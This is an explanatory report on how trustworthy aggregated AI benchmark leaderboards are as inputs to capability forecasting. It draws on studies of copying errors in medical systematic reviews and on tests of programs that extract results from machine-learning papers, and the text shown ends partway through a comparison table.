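# How Trustworthy Are Aggregated AI Leaderboards as Inputs to Forecasting?

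## What is an aggregated leaderboard, and who uses one to forecast AI?

An aggregated leaderboard is a public table that collects the test scores of many artificial intelligence (AI) models and ranks the models by them. The website or database behind the table is called an aggregator. Companies consult aggregators when choosing a model to build on. Researchers use the same data to measure how fast AI is improving and to estimate when it will reach a given level. A few safety decisions at AI companies depend partly on such estimates. If the scores are wrong or not comparable with one another, the forecasts may be wrong too.

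The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of hard science questions with four answer choices each, and the score is the share a model gets right. A high score is direct evidence of how well a model does those tasks and only indirect evidence of anything else. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch's own ranking.

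The setup of a test run is everything except the model and the tasks: the wording of the prompt, the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), the token limit on answers, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the software that runs the test. Small parts of the setup can matter a lot. When Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond, a model gets no credit for an answer that isn't in the required format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often got the format wrong.

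Each entry in an aggregator is a record of one model's score on one benchmark by a given metric. Its provenance is the recorded information about who ran the test, how and when they ran it, and where the result was published. Aggregators differ greatly in how much of this they keep. For tests it runs itself, Epoch AI stores the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question, and links the result to the model's developer and release date (*A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). For scores from elsewhere, it can give only the source's name and a link.

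### Where the numbers come from

In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) collected 721 leaderboards for large AI models and sorted them by how they worked, with some fitting more than one category. Operators collected results that other people had produced on about 66% of the leaderboards, ran the models themselves on 33%, and scored answers submitted by participants on 11%. Only 2.5% relied on head-to-head votes. The 66% share is that high largely because of one site, Papers With Code, which hosted 446 of the 721.

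Papers With Code, which closed in 2025, was the best-known aggregator that copied its scores from other sources. Software extracted some of its records from machine-learning papers and volunteers supplied the rest. Any registered user could add, change or delete a value. LLM Stats, a more recent site, copies scores from developers' announcements. Copying takes little effort, and it preserves results for old models that nobody can run now. But a copied score can be no more reliable than its source, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such leaderboards often lack any structured review of their entries.

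Other aggregators, such as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and Stanford University's HELM project, run the tests themselves. Since one team runs every test, it can hold the setup constant across models. Artificial Analysis also publishes a composite index, which combines each model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It gave the rival models' values "at their top effort settings", a detail of the setup that a ranking alone would omit.

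An aggregator that measures everything itself faces high costs, so it tends to cover fewer benchmarks. According to figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, a run of the original HELM suite can take more than a day and cost over $10,000. The operators of the Open LLM Leaderboard once had to drop a benchmark because they could not afford to rerun it on all their models. Such an aggregator also cannot test a model that its developer never released.

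Epoch AI uses both methods but keeps the results in separate tables, labeled "internal runs" and "External runs". It relies on outsiders for benchmarks that would be too expensive to run in-house. Epoch AI vouches for its own runs but acknowledges that the external ones deserve less confidence, because it has less insight into their methods and relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify submissions. A forecaster who merges the two tables loses that distinction.

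Chatbot Arena uses human votes to give models ratings much like those of chess players. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of tasks, so it is not a benchmark in the strict sense, and a model's rating depends on who votes and on which other models are in the pool.

### One score, from test run to forecast

In October 2024 Anthropic released the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that it scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. A score like this must pass through seven steps before it can influence a forecast.

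The first step is the test run. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributes the gap to setup but could not identify which part, since benchmark administrators often don't report the prompt and the temperature. At this step, a setup can hide an ability the model has or overstate it.

The next step is publication. Anthropic's 65% is a first-party score, meaning that the model's developer reports it, and Epoch's 55% is a third-party score. The risk is that a developer publishes results only for the benchmarks on which its model does well. Epoch AI acknowledges that relying on developers' results alone could bias its estimates, and it adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome.

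Then a person or a program copies the score into a database. A copying mistake is an extraction error, such as entering 56 instead of 65 or taking the number from the neighboring column of the results table.

The copied number also needs a model name and a benchmark name, and adding them is a separate step. Misattribution means attaching a correct number to the wrong model, model version, benchmark, benchmark version or metric. For example, the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score could be filed under the different Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024, or a GPQA Diamond score could be filed under GPQA, the larger benchmark that contains it.

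The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark scores to put models on one scale, even when they took different tests. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, using models that took several of them to work out how hard each benchmark is. A model needs at least four scores to get an ECI value. Combining scores can treat results from unlike setups as if they were alike. The choice of benchmarks can also change which model leads, even when every score is right. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the ECI, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks.

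The sixth step is to fit a frontier trend, which is a line through the models that had the highest score when they were released. Epoch AI fits one line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for models that do not. The October Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 134.3, is one of ten models on the non-reasoning line, which rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line is based on 13 models and rises by 14 points a year. An inflated score can put the wrong model on a line and push the true leader off it. Ordinary uncertainty in the scores can have some of the same effect. The October model's 90% interval runs from 129.9 to 138.7, which includes the central estimates of the models just before and just after it on the line.

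Finally, Epoch AI forecasts by extending the reasoning line, which reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The effect of any error in the slope grows with every month of extrapolation, and the error also shifts the date on which the line crosses any chosen level. The line has been accurate so far. Epoch fitted it to data from the start of September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that fall, when the line was between about 165 and 167.

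The output may be a judgment about whether a model reaches a capability threshold, rather than a date. Such a threshold is a level of measured ability at which a company or regulator has said that extra safeguards or a decision are due. A small error can matter a great deal if the model is close to the threshold, but hardly at all if it is far away.

In a finished table, extraction errors, misattributions and differences in test setup all appear as numbers that disagree with another source, but they need different remedies. For example, EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation that operates ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard test software and 99.9% with another program, a "Provider Adapter". The developer's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%. Either figure could be copied correctly into a database. Typing 67.2%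 would be an extraction error, and filing 99.9% under GPT-6.2 Astra would be a misattribution. Anyone could fix those mistakes by checking the source, but that would not settle which of the two correct figures to use in a table that has room for only one.

### Who forecasts from these data

Epoch AI both keeps the records and uses them heavily. It has extended the frontier trend, and in an April 2026 report it used the ECI and three other measures to argue that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. It also converts scores into time, and estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

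Epoch AI and the scholars who study its data overlap. Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind developed the method behind the ECI in a 2025 collaboration named "Rosetta Stone."

The clearest case inside an AI company is Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. It combines Epoch's public records with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and covers about 300 models. Few scores link the two sets, so its values are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a set of notes on the index, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, used Anthropic's version to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic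 Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

That estimate varies a good deal with analytical choices, even when the records contain no errors. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes a smaller change, from about 1.7 to about 1.9, to including recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Copying errors would have to be fairly large to matter next to changes of this size.

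In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The index was only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so benchmark trends are a large share of what outsiders can check.

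Governments tend to get this data through advisers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review written for the research organization RAND, advises mainly US policymakers and is not itself a government forecast. It recommends planning around a range of scenarios, with concrete triggers for reassessment, and suggests expanding Epoch AI's tracking as part of the forecasting infrastructure. It also describes that infrastructure as immature, partly because so few long-range AI forecasts can be checked yet that nobody knows how accurate the methods are.

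The same review includes prediction platforms, where many people forecast the same question and the site combines their answers. On one of them, Metaculus, the median forecast date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters have also had to predict the highest value the ECI will reach, so the index is used to score forecasts as well as to inform them.

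### Wrong records and sound trends

A database can contain many errors and still give a sound trend. If every model's ECI were two points too high, the slope of the trend line would be the same, and random copying mistakes partly cancel out when an index pools dozens of benchmarks. Errors in a benchmark can also have little effect on a ranking. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the order of the models stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which compile their indices separately, also had the same two models at the top in November 2026, which offers some reassurance.

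A forecast can also be wrong when the database has few errors. The reasoning line has only 13 models, so one bad record could tilt it even if the error rate across the whole database were close to zero, especially if the model had just four scores. The slope would also be too steep if developers' own scores had begun to run higher than independent ones only in the last year or two, even if every record matched its source exactly. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to how far off a forecast is, and the two have to be measured separately.

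## How often do people make mistakes when copying results from papers into a database?

Medical researchers have been measuring copying errors for about twenty years, because many treatment decisions depend on copied numbers. A systematic review gathers all the studies on one question, such as whether a drug causes heart failure. Reviewers read the report of each clinical trial and copy the results into a table much like an aggregator's database, a step called data extraction. Many reviews then include a meta-analysis, which pools the results into a single estimate much like a composite index.

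Most studies of copying errors find at least one in more than half of the reviews or meta-analyses they check. The share of individual values that are wrong can be far lower, about 2% to 4% in databases with professional staff. Correcting the errors usually changes the pooled estimate only slightly, but in a small share of cases it reverses the conclusion.

### The first counts

In one of the first counts, published in 2005, Jones and colleagues rechecked reviews by Cochrane, an international organization whose handbook is a standard guide to such work. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that they found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports errors in half of 42 reviews. The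 two accounts may differ only in which reviews they count, since 20 is 48% of 42. Jones and colleagues reported that every error changed a summary result but none changed a review's conclusions.

In 2007 Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 27 meta-analyses of outcomes that doctors measure on a scale, such as pain. Two reviewers independently re-extracted the data for two randomly chosen trials from each meta-analysis. In 17 of the 27 (63%), the published data for at least one of the two trials were wrong. In seven of ten meta-analyses with such errors, the pooled estimate was off by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

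Mathes and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2016 and found six studies that met their criteria. They concluded that errors are very common, with rates of up to 50%, but have only a moderate effect on results. In one of the six studies, Carroll and colleagues compared their own review with two others that used the same eight trials. Depending on the review and the outcome, between 8% and 42% of the extracted data disagreed with Carroll's review. The pooled risk ratios, which compare how often something happens in the treated and untreated groups, differed by only 0.01 to 0.05. Carroll's team treated its own review as correct, so any mistake in it would be counted as an error in the other two.

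### Five kinds of error

Xu and colleagues did the largest count of these errors in medicine. They checked 201 systematic reviews of side effects, published between 2015 and 2020, which contained 829 meta-analyses and data from 10,386 trials. For each trial, a review needed the number of people in the treatment and comparison groups, and the number in each group who had the side effect. Xu and colleagues looked for those numbers in the original paper, its supplements, the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov and drug companies' websites. They counted an error if the review's data did not match, unless the reviewers said they had obtained data directly from the trial's authors.

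By this standard, 17% of the trials had an error, and 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews included at least one trial with an error. The team sorted the 1,762 errors into five types.

| Type | Share of errors | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 49.2% | The value is incorrect, because of a typing mistake, a miscalculation or a number taken from another outcome | A review gave 482 patients with heart failure instead of 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity |
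| Ambiguous | 29.9% | No source contains the value, and the reviewers do not explain how they got it | A review gave 9 and 17 heart failure patients in the two groups of a trial that reported only 14 cardiac events in total |
| Zero-assumption | 12.5% | The trial did not report the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero | A review gave zero severe infections for a trial that reported nothing meeting the definition |
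| Misidentification | 6.5% | The reviewers left out a trial that belonged, included one that did not, or counted one twice | A review entered two publications of the same trial as two trials |
| Mismatching | 1.9% | The values are right but are in the wrong group | A review gave group sizes of 53 and 55 instead of 55 and 53 |

The 17% partly measures poor documentation. An ambiguous value may be correct, since the team could establish only that nobody outside the review could trace it. Excluding the ambiguous errors lowers the rate per trial to about 12%. Also excluding the assumed zeros, which Xu and colleagues treat as a special case of ambiguity, lowers it to about 10%.

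The mismatching share underestimates how often people attach a correct number to the wrong thing. In the heart failure example, the figure of 482 was in the trial's report but belonged to another outcome, and Xu's scheme counts that as a numerical error. In an AI database, the same mistake would be a misattribution. Someone who checked only that the number appeared in the paper would have missed it.

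### Does a second person help?

The usual safeguard is for two people to extract the data separately and settle their disagreements. Of the 201 reviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 167 reported having two extractors, and most of those still had errors. The odds of an error were about the same with and without a second person (odds ratio 0.9), but the 95% interval ran from 0.3 to 2.5, so a large benefit is still possible.

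Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the practice in an experiment in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, published in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*. An earlier version with the same title, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), gives more detail. The extractors were 100 postgraduate students of medicine and health sciences, in their second year or later, at three centers in China. Each had studied systematic reviews, was preparing one, or had worked on one. They read trial reports in English, which was not their native language.

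Each student extracted the same four numbers from each of 20 trials, ten of drugs and ten of other treatments. The researchers counted any difference from the trial report as an error, except that they accepted both of the usual ways to count participants, either everyone assigned to a treatment or only those who followed the plan. Afterwards, 43 pairs of students compared answers and discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

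The share of trials in which students had at least one number wrong fell from 65% before the comparison to 45% afterwards for drug trials, and from 60% to 40% for the others. The share of individual numbers that were wrong fell from 36% to 24% for drug trials and from 34% to 21% for the others. The checking took a median of 27 minutes, while initially extracting ten trials took about 80 minutes.

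Checking did not reduce mismatching errors, which affected 10% of trials before the pairs met and 13% afterwards, a rise small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that students concentrated on whether a value was correct and overlooked whether it was in the right group. This matters for AI data because results are easy to misattribute.

The experiment is weaker evidence for double-checking than its randomized design suggests. The students were randomly assigned which set of trials to read first, but every pair checked its work, so the benefit of checking was measured by comparing results before and after. Some of that benefit could come from simply looking at the data again. The students' error rates were also far higher than those in published work. Xu's four experienced extractors had error rates of 0.5% to 5.4% before colleagues checked their work.

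Two earlier experiments found smaller benefits, but both compared two independent extractors with one extractor whose work a second person verified, so two people saw the data either way. Buscemi and colleagues found error rates of 14.5% with independent extraction and 17.7% with verification. Li and colleagues found 15% and 16%.

Mathes and colleagues later mislabeled Buscemi's result in their review. In the text, they call 21.7% a "risk difference", which would mean a gap of 21.7 percentage points. The gap between 17.7% and 14.5% is actually 3.2 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms, and the review's table correctly gives 21.7% as a relative difference. The mistake is in a peer-reviewed paper about extraction errors, for which one person extracted the data and a second verified them.

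The evidence on whether experience reduces errors is mixed. In the student trial, students with experience made errors in 53% of trials, compared with 68% for those without. Horton and colleagues, whose study is also in Mathes's review, found total error rates of about 25% whether reviewers had minimal, moderate or substantial experience.

### Mistakes and judgment calls

Two careful people can also extract different numbers from the same paper without either being wrong. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work of ten medical reviews from November 2020. Two experienced researchers, who had not seen the original results, chose the eligible trials, extracted the data and redid the calculations. Of the 46 trial results that both they and the original reviewers extracted, 19 (41%) differed for reasons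 other than software.

Few of those differences were plain mistakes by the original reviewers. In the first round, the team traced only three of the 27 discrepancies it found to reviewer errors. Seven came from reading values off graphs, and seven more came from reviewers not specifying which of several results they had taken from a paper. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, and one remained unexplained.

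Psychologists have found the same mixture. In *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020) tried to recompute 500 effect sizes (measures of how strong an effect or relationship is) from 33 meta-analyses. They failed for 224 (45%). They got a different answer for 74, could not tell how the meta-analysis had calculated the effect size for 96, and found that the original study did not report enough information for 54.

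Maassen's team had more trouble reproducing numbers that needed more arithmetic. They could not reproduce 57% of standardized mean differences, which an extractor normally has to calculate from averages and standard deviations. They could not reproduce 33% of correlations, which an extractor can often copy straight from the page.

Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues re-extracted 5,703 effect sizes from 246 studies of sexual signals, such as plumage and song, for *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* (2025). They could compare individual values for 30 meta-analyses, and the published values agreed with theirs on average in only 14. Many published values were about the right size but had the wrong sign, turning a positive relationship into a negative one. The meta-analyses also missed an average of 16% of the relevant effect sizes in the papers they used. None of the meta-analyses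 stated which page, table or figure a value came from, which made the comparison slow and uncertain.

### Databases with professional staff

Biologists maintain permanent databases of published findings, which are closer to an AI aggregator than one-off reviews are. *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues, 2014) tested two of them: EcoCyc, which covers the bacterium *E. coli*, and the Candida Genome Database, which covers a group of yeasts. Scientists with doctorates read papers and enter the facts by hand. People from other institutions looked at randomly chosen genes, selected up to five facts about each and checked whether the cited paper supported them.

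The checkers reported 21 errors in 633 facts. Database curators reviewed the reports, with the checkers' approval, and reduced the number to ten, or 1.6%. In some of the other cases, the checker was wrong. In four, the fact was true but the database cited the wrong paper. The team did not count these because they would not mislead a biologist, but in an AI database they would be provenance errors, since a forecaster needs to know who ran a test. The sample is small, and the 95% intervals for the two databases reach 2.8% and 3.6%.

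Other checks of biological databases gave slightly higher rates. Keseler and colleagues cite an average error rate of 3.8% for records of which proteins interact. *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* re-examined 4,111 interactions in its own yeast database and found errors in around 4%. These rates cover only recorded interactions, not ones the databases missed. The yeast paper also compared its database with others that had drawn on the same papers, and found that its own had missed 5% to 20% of the interactions and the others 36% to 50%.

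### From one value to a whole review

The rates so far range from 1.6% to 85%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Suppose that 2% of the values in a database are wrong and that the errors are independent. A review with 50 values then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^50), and a review with 200 values has a 98% chance. If reviews are large, 85% of them can contain an error even when the copying is very careful.

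Errors cluster, so simply running this calculation backwards would not give the correct rate per value. In the student experiment, 36% of the values from drug trials were wrong. If those errors had been independent, about 84% of trials would have had at least one wrong value among the four, but only 65% did. The psychology data show the same pattern. Maassen and colleagues fitted a model in which one effect size has a 54% chance of being reproducible. If errors were independent, all five effect sizes in a set would be reproducible less than 5% of the time, but the model's estimate is 17%. One confusing paper or careless extractor can produce many errors at once, while other reviews have none.

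Even specialists can easily mix up denominators. Hamilton and colleagues describe their 11% rate of reviewer errors as consistent with the 17% that Xu and colleagues found, although the 11% is a share of discrepancies (three of 27) and the 17% is a share of all the trials checked. Both teams in Hamilton's study had extracted data from 40 trial reports at that stage, so the figure comparable to Xu's would be about 7.5% (three of 40).

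The definition of an error also varies. Tang's team counted any wrong digit, Xu's team included values it could not trace, and Maassen's team ignored differences below a small cutoff. Two rates may therefore not measure the same thing, even if they have the same denominator.

### How often errors change the conclusion

One reading of this evidence is that errors are common but mostly harmless. When Maassen's team put in its own values, none of the 33 pooled effects in psychology gained or lost statistical significance, the usual test of whether a result is too large to put down to chance. Of the ten medical meta-analyses that Hamilton's team repeated, five still differed from the originals by more than 10%, either in the pooled estimate or in the width of its margin of error, but none differed in direction or significance once the team had corrected its own mistakes.

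Random errors partly cancel out in pooled results, as they do in a composite index. Maassen's team got a larger effect size than the published one in 162 cases and a smaller one in 165. In Xu's data, correcting the errors made the pooled effect smaller in 151 meta-analyses and larger in 137.

The other reading is that these errors are too serious to ignore in medicine because they sometimes reverse a conclusion. Xu and colleagues recalculated the 288 meta-analyses whose errors were all unambiguous. The pooled estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 of them and by at least 50% in 13. It changed direction in ten (3.5%) and gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). In one case, the published odds ratio of 3.82 implied a large and significant harm, but the corrected ratio of 0.93 implied none.

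Side effects are rare, so a small copying error can change the result a lot. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 100 patients, in which two people die in the treatment group and one in the comparison group. The risk of death is twice as high with the treatment, but if a reviewer copies the two as a one, the difference disappears. Of the meta-analyses with two or more types of error, 28% changed by at least 20%, compared with 10% of those with a single type.

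Ford and colleagues, whose work Hamilton's team summarizes, found a higher rate of reversals. They redid 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, and four (25%) gained or lost statistical significance. But the original reviewers had missed 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35, so the 80 extraction errors were only part of the cause. In ecology, five of 41 meta-analyses changed in direction or significance with the new and missing data. Pollo and colleagues still consider the literature fairly reliable because the estimates changed little.

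The two readings are compatible, and the milder one better fits a typical result. Xu's 6.6% applies only to meta-analyses that contained errors. Counting the 275 without errors, about 3.4% gained or lost significance. The true share may be higher, since nobody can recalculate the 266 with ambiguous errors. Hamilton found no reversals, but in only ten cases, so the 95% interval for the reversal rate extends to 28%. Two of the ten did change when the team made different choices about doubtful data.

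Statistical significance depends on a cutoff, so a tiny correction can change whether a result near the cutoff counts as significant, while a large correction may make no difference to a result far from it.

### What carries over to AI results

The copying errors found in medical reviews can also happen with AI papers. A trial report may give several outcomes, time points and patient groups, and reviewers often fail to record which they used. A results table in an AI paper may list one model in several sizes, with different prompts and numbers of attempts, under labels that only its authors fully understand. In both cases, one person can copy a real number from the wrong row and a second person can approve it. A database may also count one test run twice if it appears in a developer's announcement and on a leaderboard, just as a medical review may count one trial twice.

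Copying benchmark scores differs from medical data extraction in other ways, some of which should make errors less likely and others more likely. Most benchmark scores are single percentages that need no calculation, and the gap between correlations and standardized mean differences in psychology suggests that this should make them easier to copy. But medical extractors usually have some training, whereas Papers With Code relied on volunteers and software. The best medical reviews also follow a written protocol that specifies in advance which numbers to take, though only 54 of Xu's 201 reviews reported having one, so this advantage is smaller than official guidance implies. An error rate such as 17% per trial or 1.6% per fact therefore cannot replace a direct check of an AI database.

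Averaging also does less to reduce the effect of copying errors in a frontier trend than in a meta-analysis, because a frontier trend includes only the leading models. A model is more likely to be included if an error raised its score and more likely to be left out if an error lowered it. Even random copying errors would therefore tend to raise the trend line.

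## How accurate are databases of AI results built from papers?

No one appears to have published an audit that compares a random sample of records from a live AI aggregator with their sources. The closest evidence comes from tests of programs that extract results from papers, and from small checks of the databases those programs produce. In the best of those checks, 1% to 2% of the numbers were wrong, and about 5% of the records had a wrong number or benchmark name. Missing results seem to be more common than wrong ones.

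### Papers With Code

Papers With Code became the standard place to look up machine-learning results in 2018, according to *What happened to Papers with Code?*, a history by Codesota, a site that hopes to replace it. Each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric, such as accuracy at classifying images from the ImageNet photo collection. Coursera cites early figures from Papers With Code co-founder Robert Stojnic of more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. The archive eventually grew to 79,817 papers and 9,327 benchmarks, according to Codesota's *How it works*.

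Volunteers added results by opening a paper in the site's labeling tool and entering the task, dataset, metric and score. Other users could review and revise each entry. In *AXCELL* (2020), Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, including Stojnic, acknowledged that copying results by hand can be "laborious and error-prone" and that people omit or misreport some results.

*Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes errors in the Papers With Code entry for a 2018 paper by Xin and colleagues. The paper reported six results on standard language tasks. The entry left out three of them, for recognizing names in German, Spanish and Dutch text, and gave the dataset for a fourth as Penn Treebank instead of CoNLL-2000. Şahinuç and colleagues concluded that a large portion of community leaderboards were incomplete and that some contained incorrect information, but they did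 not estimate an error rate. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) similarly describes a paper that used four image and video datasets but appeared under only one of them.

Meta, which had acquired the site, closed it on July 24 or 25, 2025. The old address now redirects to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which did not continue the results tables. The data are still public under a license that allows reuse, but volunteers no longer correct them, so mistakes will remain unless the people who reuse the data fix them.

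The successors are much smaller. Codesota had indexed 1,519 of the old results and runs some benchmarks itself. In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee launched a new site at a similar address, paperswithcode.co, where AI reads each submitted paper and adds its tags and scores. It had about 3,000 results after a week, according to *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026). Niels was then verifying the results personally, which would be hard to keep up at the scale of the original.

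### What researchers did with the data

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used Papers With Code to study how progress unfolds on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. It found that a large fraction quickly approached saturation, where scores have little room left to rise.

Before the analysis, they organized the tasks into a hierarchy and standardized the metrics by hand. The same group describes the cleaned database in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021). It has 1,995 entries for performance metrics, which suggests how much sorting the raw data needed. Standardizing names makes records comparable, but it does not catch copying errors in the scores.

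A single wrong score can matter in this kind of analysis because Ott and colleagues traced only the results that set a new record. Suppose the true scores on a benchmark were 60, 70, 75 and 80, and a volunteer entered the 70 as 90. Neither 75 nor 80 would then count as a record, so the curve would show a jump from 60 to 90 followed by stagnation, instead of steady progress. Scattered errors like this are unlikely to overturn a finding about thousands of benchmarks, but they could easily mislead someone forecasting a single one.

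About half of the benchmarks (49%) had results from fewer than three different dates. Leaderboards with so little activity probably had few readers to notice mistakes.

### How a program extracts a result

Kardas and colleagues built AxCell, the software that helped the volunteers at Papers With Code. It processes a paper's source file in four steps.

First it finds the results. It sorts the paper's tables into main results, ablations (tests of variations on the paper's own method) and irrelevant tables. It then labels each cell that isn't a number as a dataset, a metric, the paper's own model, somebody else's model or something else. To choose a label, it looks up where the paper's text mentions the cell's contents, because a table may give only an abbreviation.

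Next, AxCell links each number to a leaderboard. The clues may be far apart, with the dataset in a column heading, the words "test set" in the caption and the task in the introduction. AxCell uses them to estimate which of 3,445 known leaderboards the number most likely belongs to. Finally, it converts the score to a standard format, discards low-confidence links and results for other people's models, and keeps only the best remaining score for each leaderboard.

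The last rule can turn random errors into inflated scores. If the program mistakenly links a higher number to a leaderboard, that number replaces the correct one, but the program usually discards a lower number linked by mistake. In one test, AxCell lost 6.5% of the correct records because misclassified records had replaced them.

Kardas and colleagues measured precision, the share of extracted records that are correct, and recall, the share of reference records that the program finds. For complete records of task, dataset, metric and score, precision was 37% and recall was 23%. When the score was left out, precision was 68% and recall was 48%. A program can often identify the benchmark from the paper's text, but to get the score it also has to find the right table, row and column.

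The team traced the errors in papers on semantic segmentation, which means labeling every pixel in an image. AxCell got 29% of the records entirely right. It assigned another 43% to the wrong task, dataset or metric, most often because it confused the validation set, which developers use while building a model, with the test set. It also mixed up variants of the same metric.

On Papers With Code, a person picked the number and AxCell suggested five leaderboards for it, so these figures do not mean that 63% of the site's records were wrong. In tests on tables that people had already labeled, the five suggestions included the right leaderboard for 81% of speech recognition results and 97% of segmentation results. Nobody has reported how often the site's users then chose the wrong leaderboard.

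### When the answer key has errors

Kardas and colleagues took the reference answers for their main test from Papers With Code, so the test treated any errors on the site as correct. This can distort a score. For example, the paper by Xin and colleagues reports six results, but its database entry lists only three, one of which is wrong. If the other two are right, a program that extracted all six results perfectly would score 33% for precision (two of six) and 67% for recall (two of three).

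Errors in the labels can also make a program look more accurate than it is. Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2021), in *Automated Mining of Leaderboards for Empirical AI Research*, trained a program on Papers With Code labels and tested it on more of them, without correcting either set by hand. It reached an F1 score of 93%. (F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.) But a program trained this way can learn the site's habitual mistakes and get credit for repeating them. The 93% measures agreement with the database, which could be high even if the database were often wrong. The task was also easier than AxCell's, because the program did not have to extract scores, only judge whether a given combination of task, dataset and metric belonged to a paper.

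*A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) compared ten extraction systems and the datasets used to test them. Most of the datasets took their answers from community leaderboards. Of those derived from Papers With Code, only SciREX had been corrected by hand.

To avoid the circularity, Şahinuç and colleagues read 43 language-processing papers and recorded the best result for every combination of task, dataset and metric. On the 36 papers AxCell could process, its precision was 33%, close to the 37% in its original test, which is some evidence that errors in Papers With Code had not greatly inflated the original figure. Recall was only 14%, perhaps partly because the new answer key included results that no volunteer had entered.

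### Do newer models do better?

Şahinuç and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, which did much better than AxCell, with an F1 score of 55% for complete records. It was good at identifying the task, dataset and metric but weaker at extracting the score. The team examined 58 wrong or missing scores from the five papers where it did worst. The model had missed 21 of them and confused 18 with material in the appendix. It had confused the other 19 with values elsewhere in the paper's tables, sometimes swapping development and test sets.

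*MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) is a harder test built from the same 43 papers. It includes all 3,568 results from their main text and tables, while the earlier dataset had 295. When models could choose names from a list, the best F1 score for complete records was 49%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a list, the best was 30%, from OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Test | Source of reference answers | Task | Dataset | Metric | Score | Complete record |
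|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardas and colleagues, AxCell | Papers With Code | 63% | 57% | 63% | Not given | 29% |
| Şahinuç and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | People reading 43 papers | 91% | 89% | 87% | 69% | 55% |
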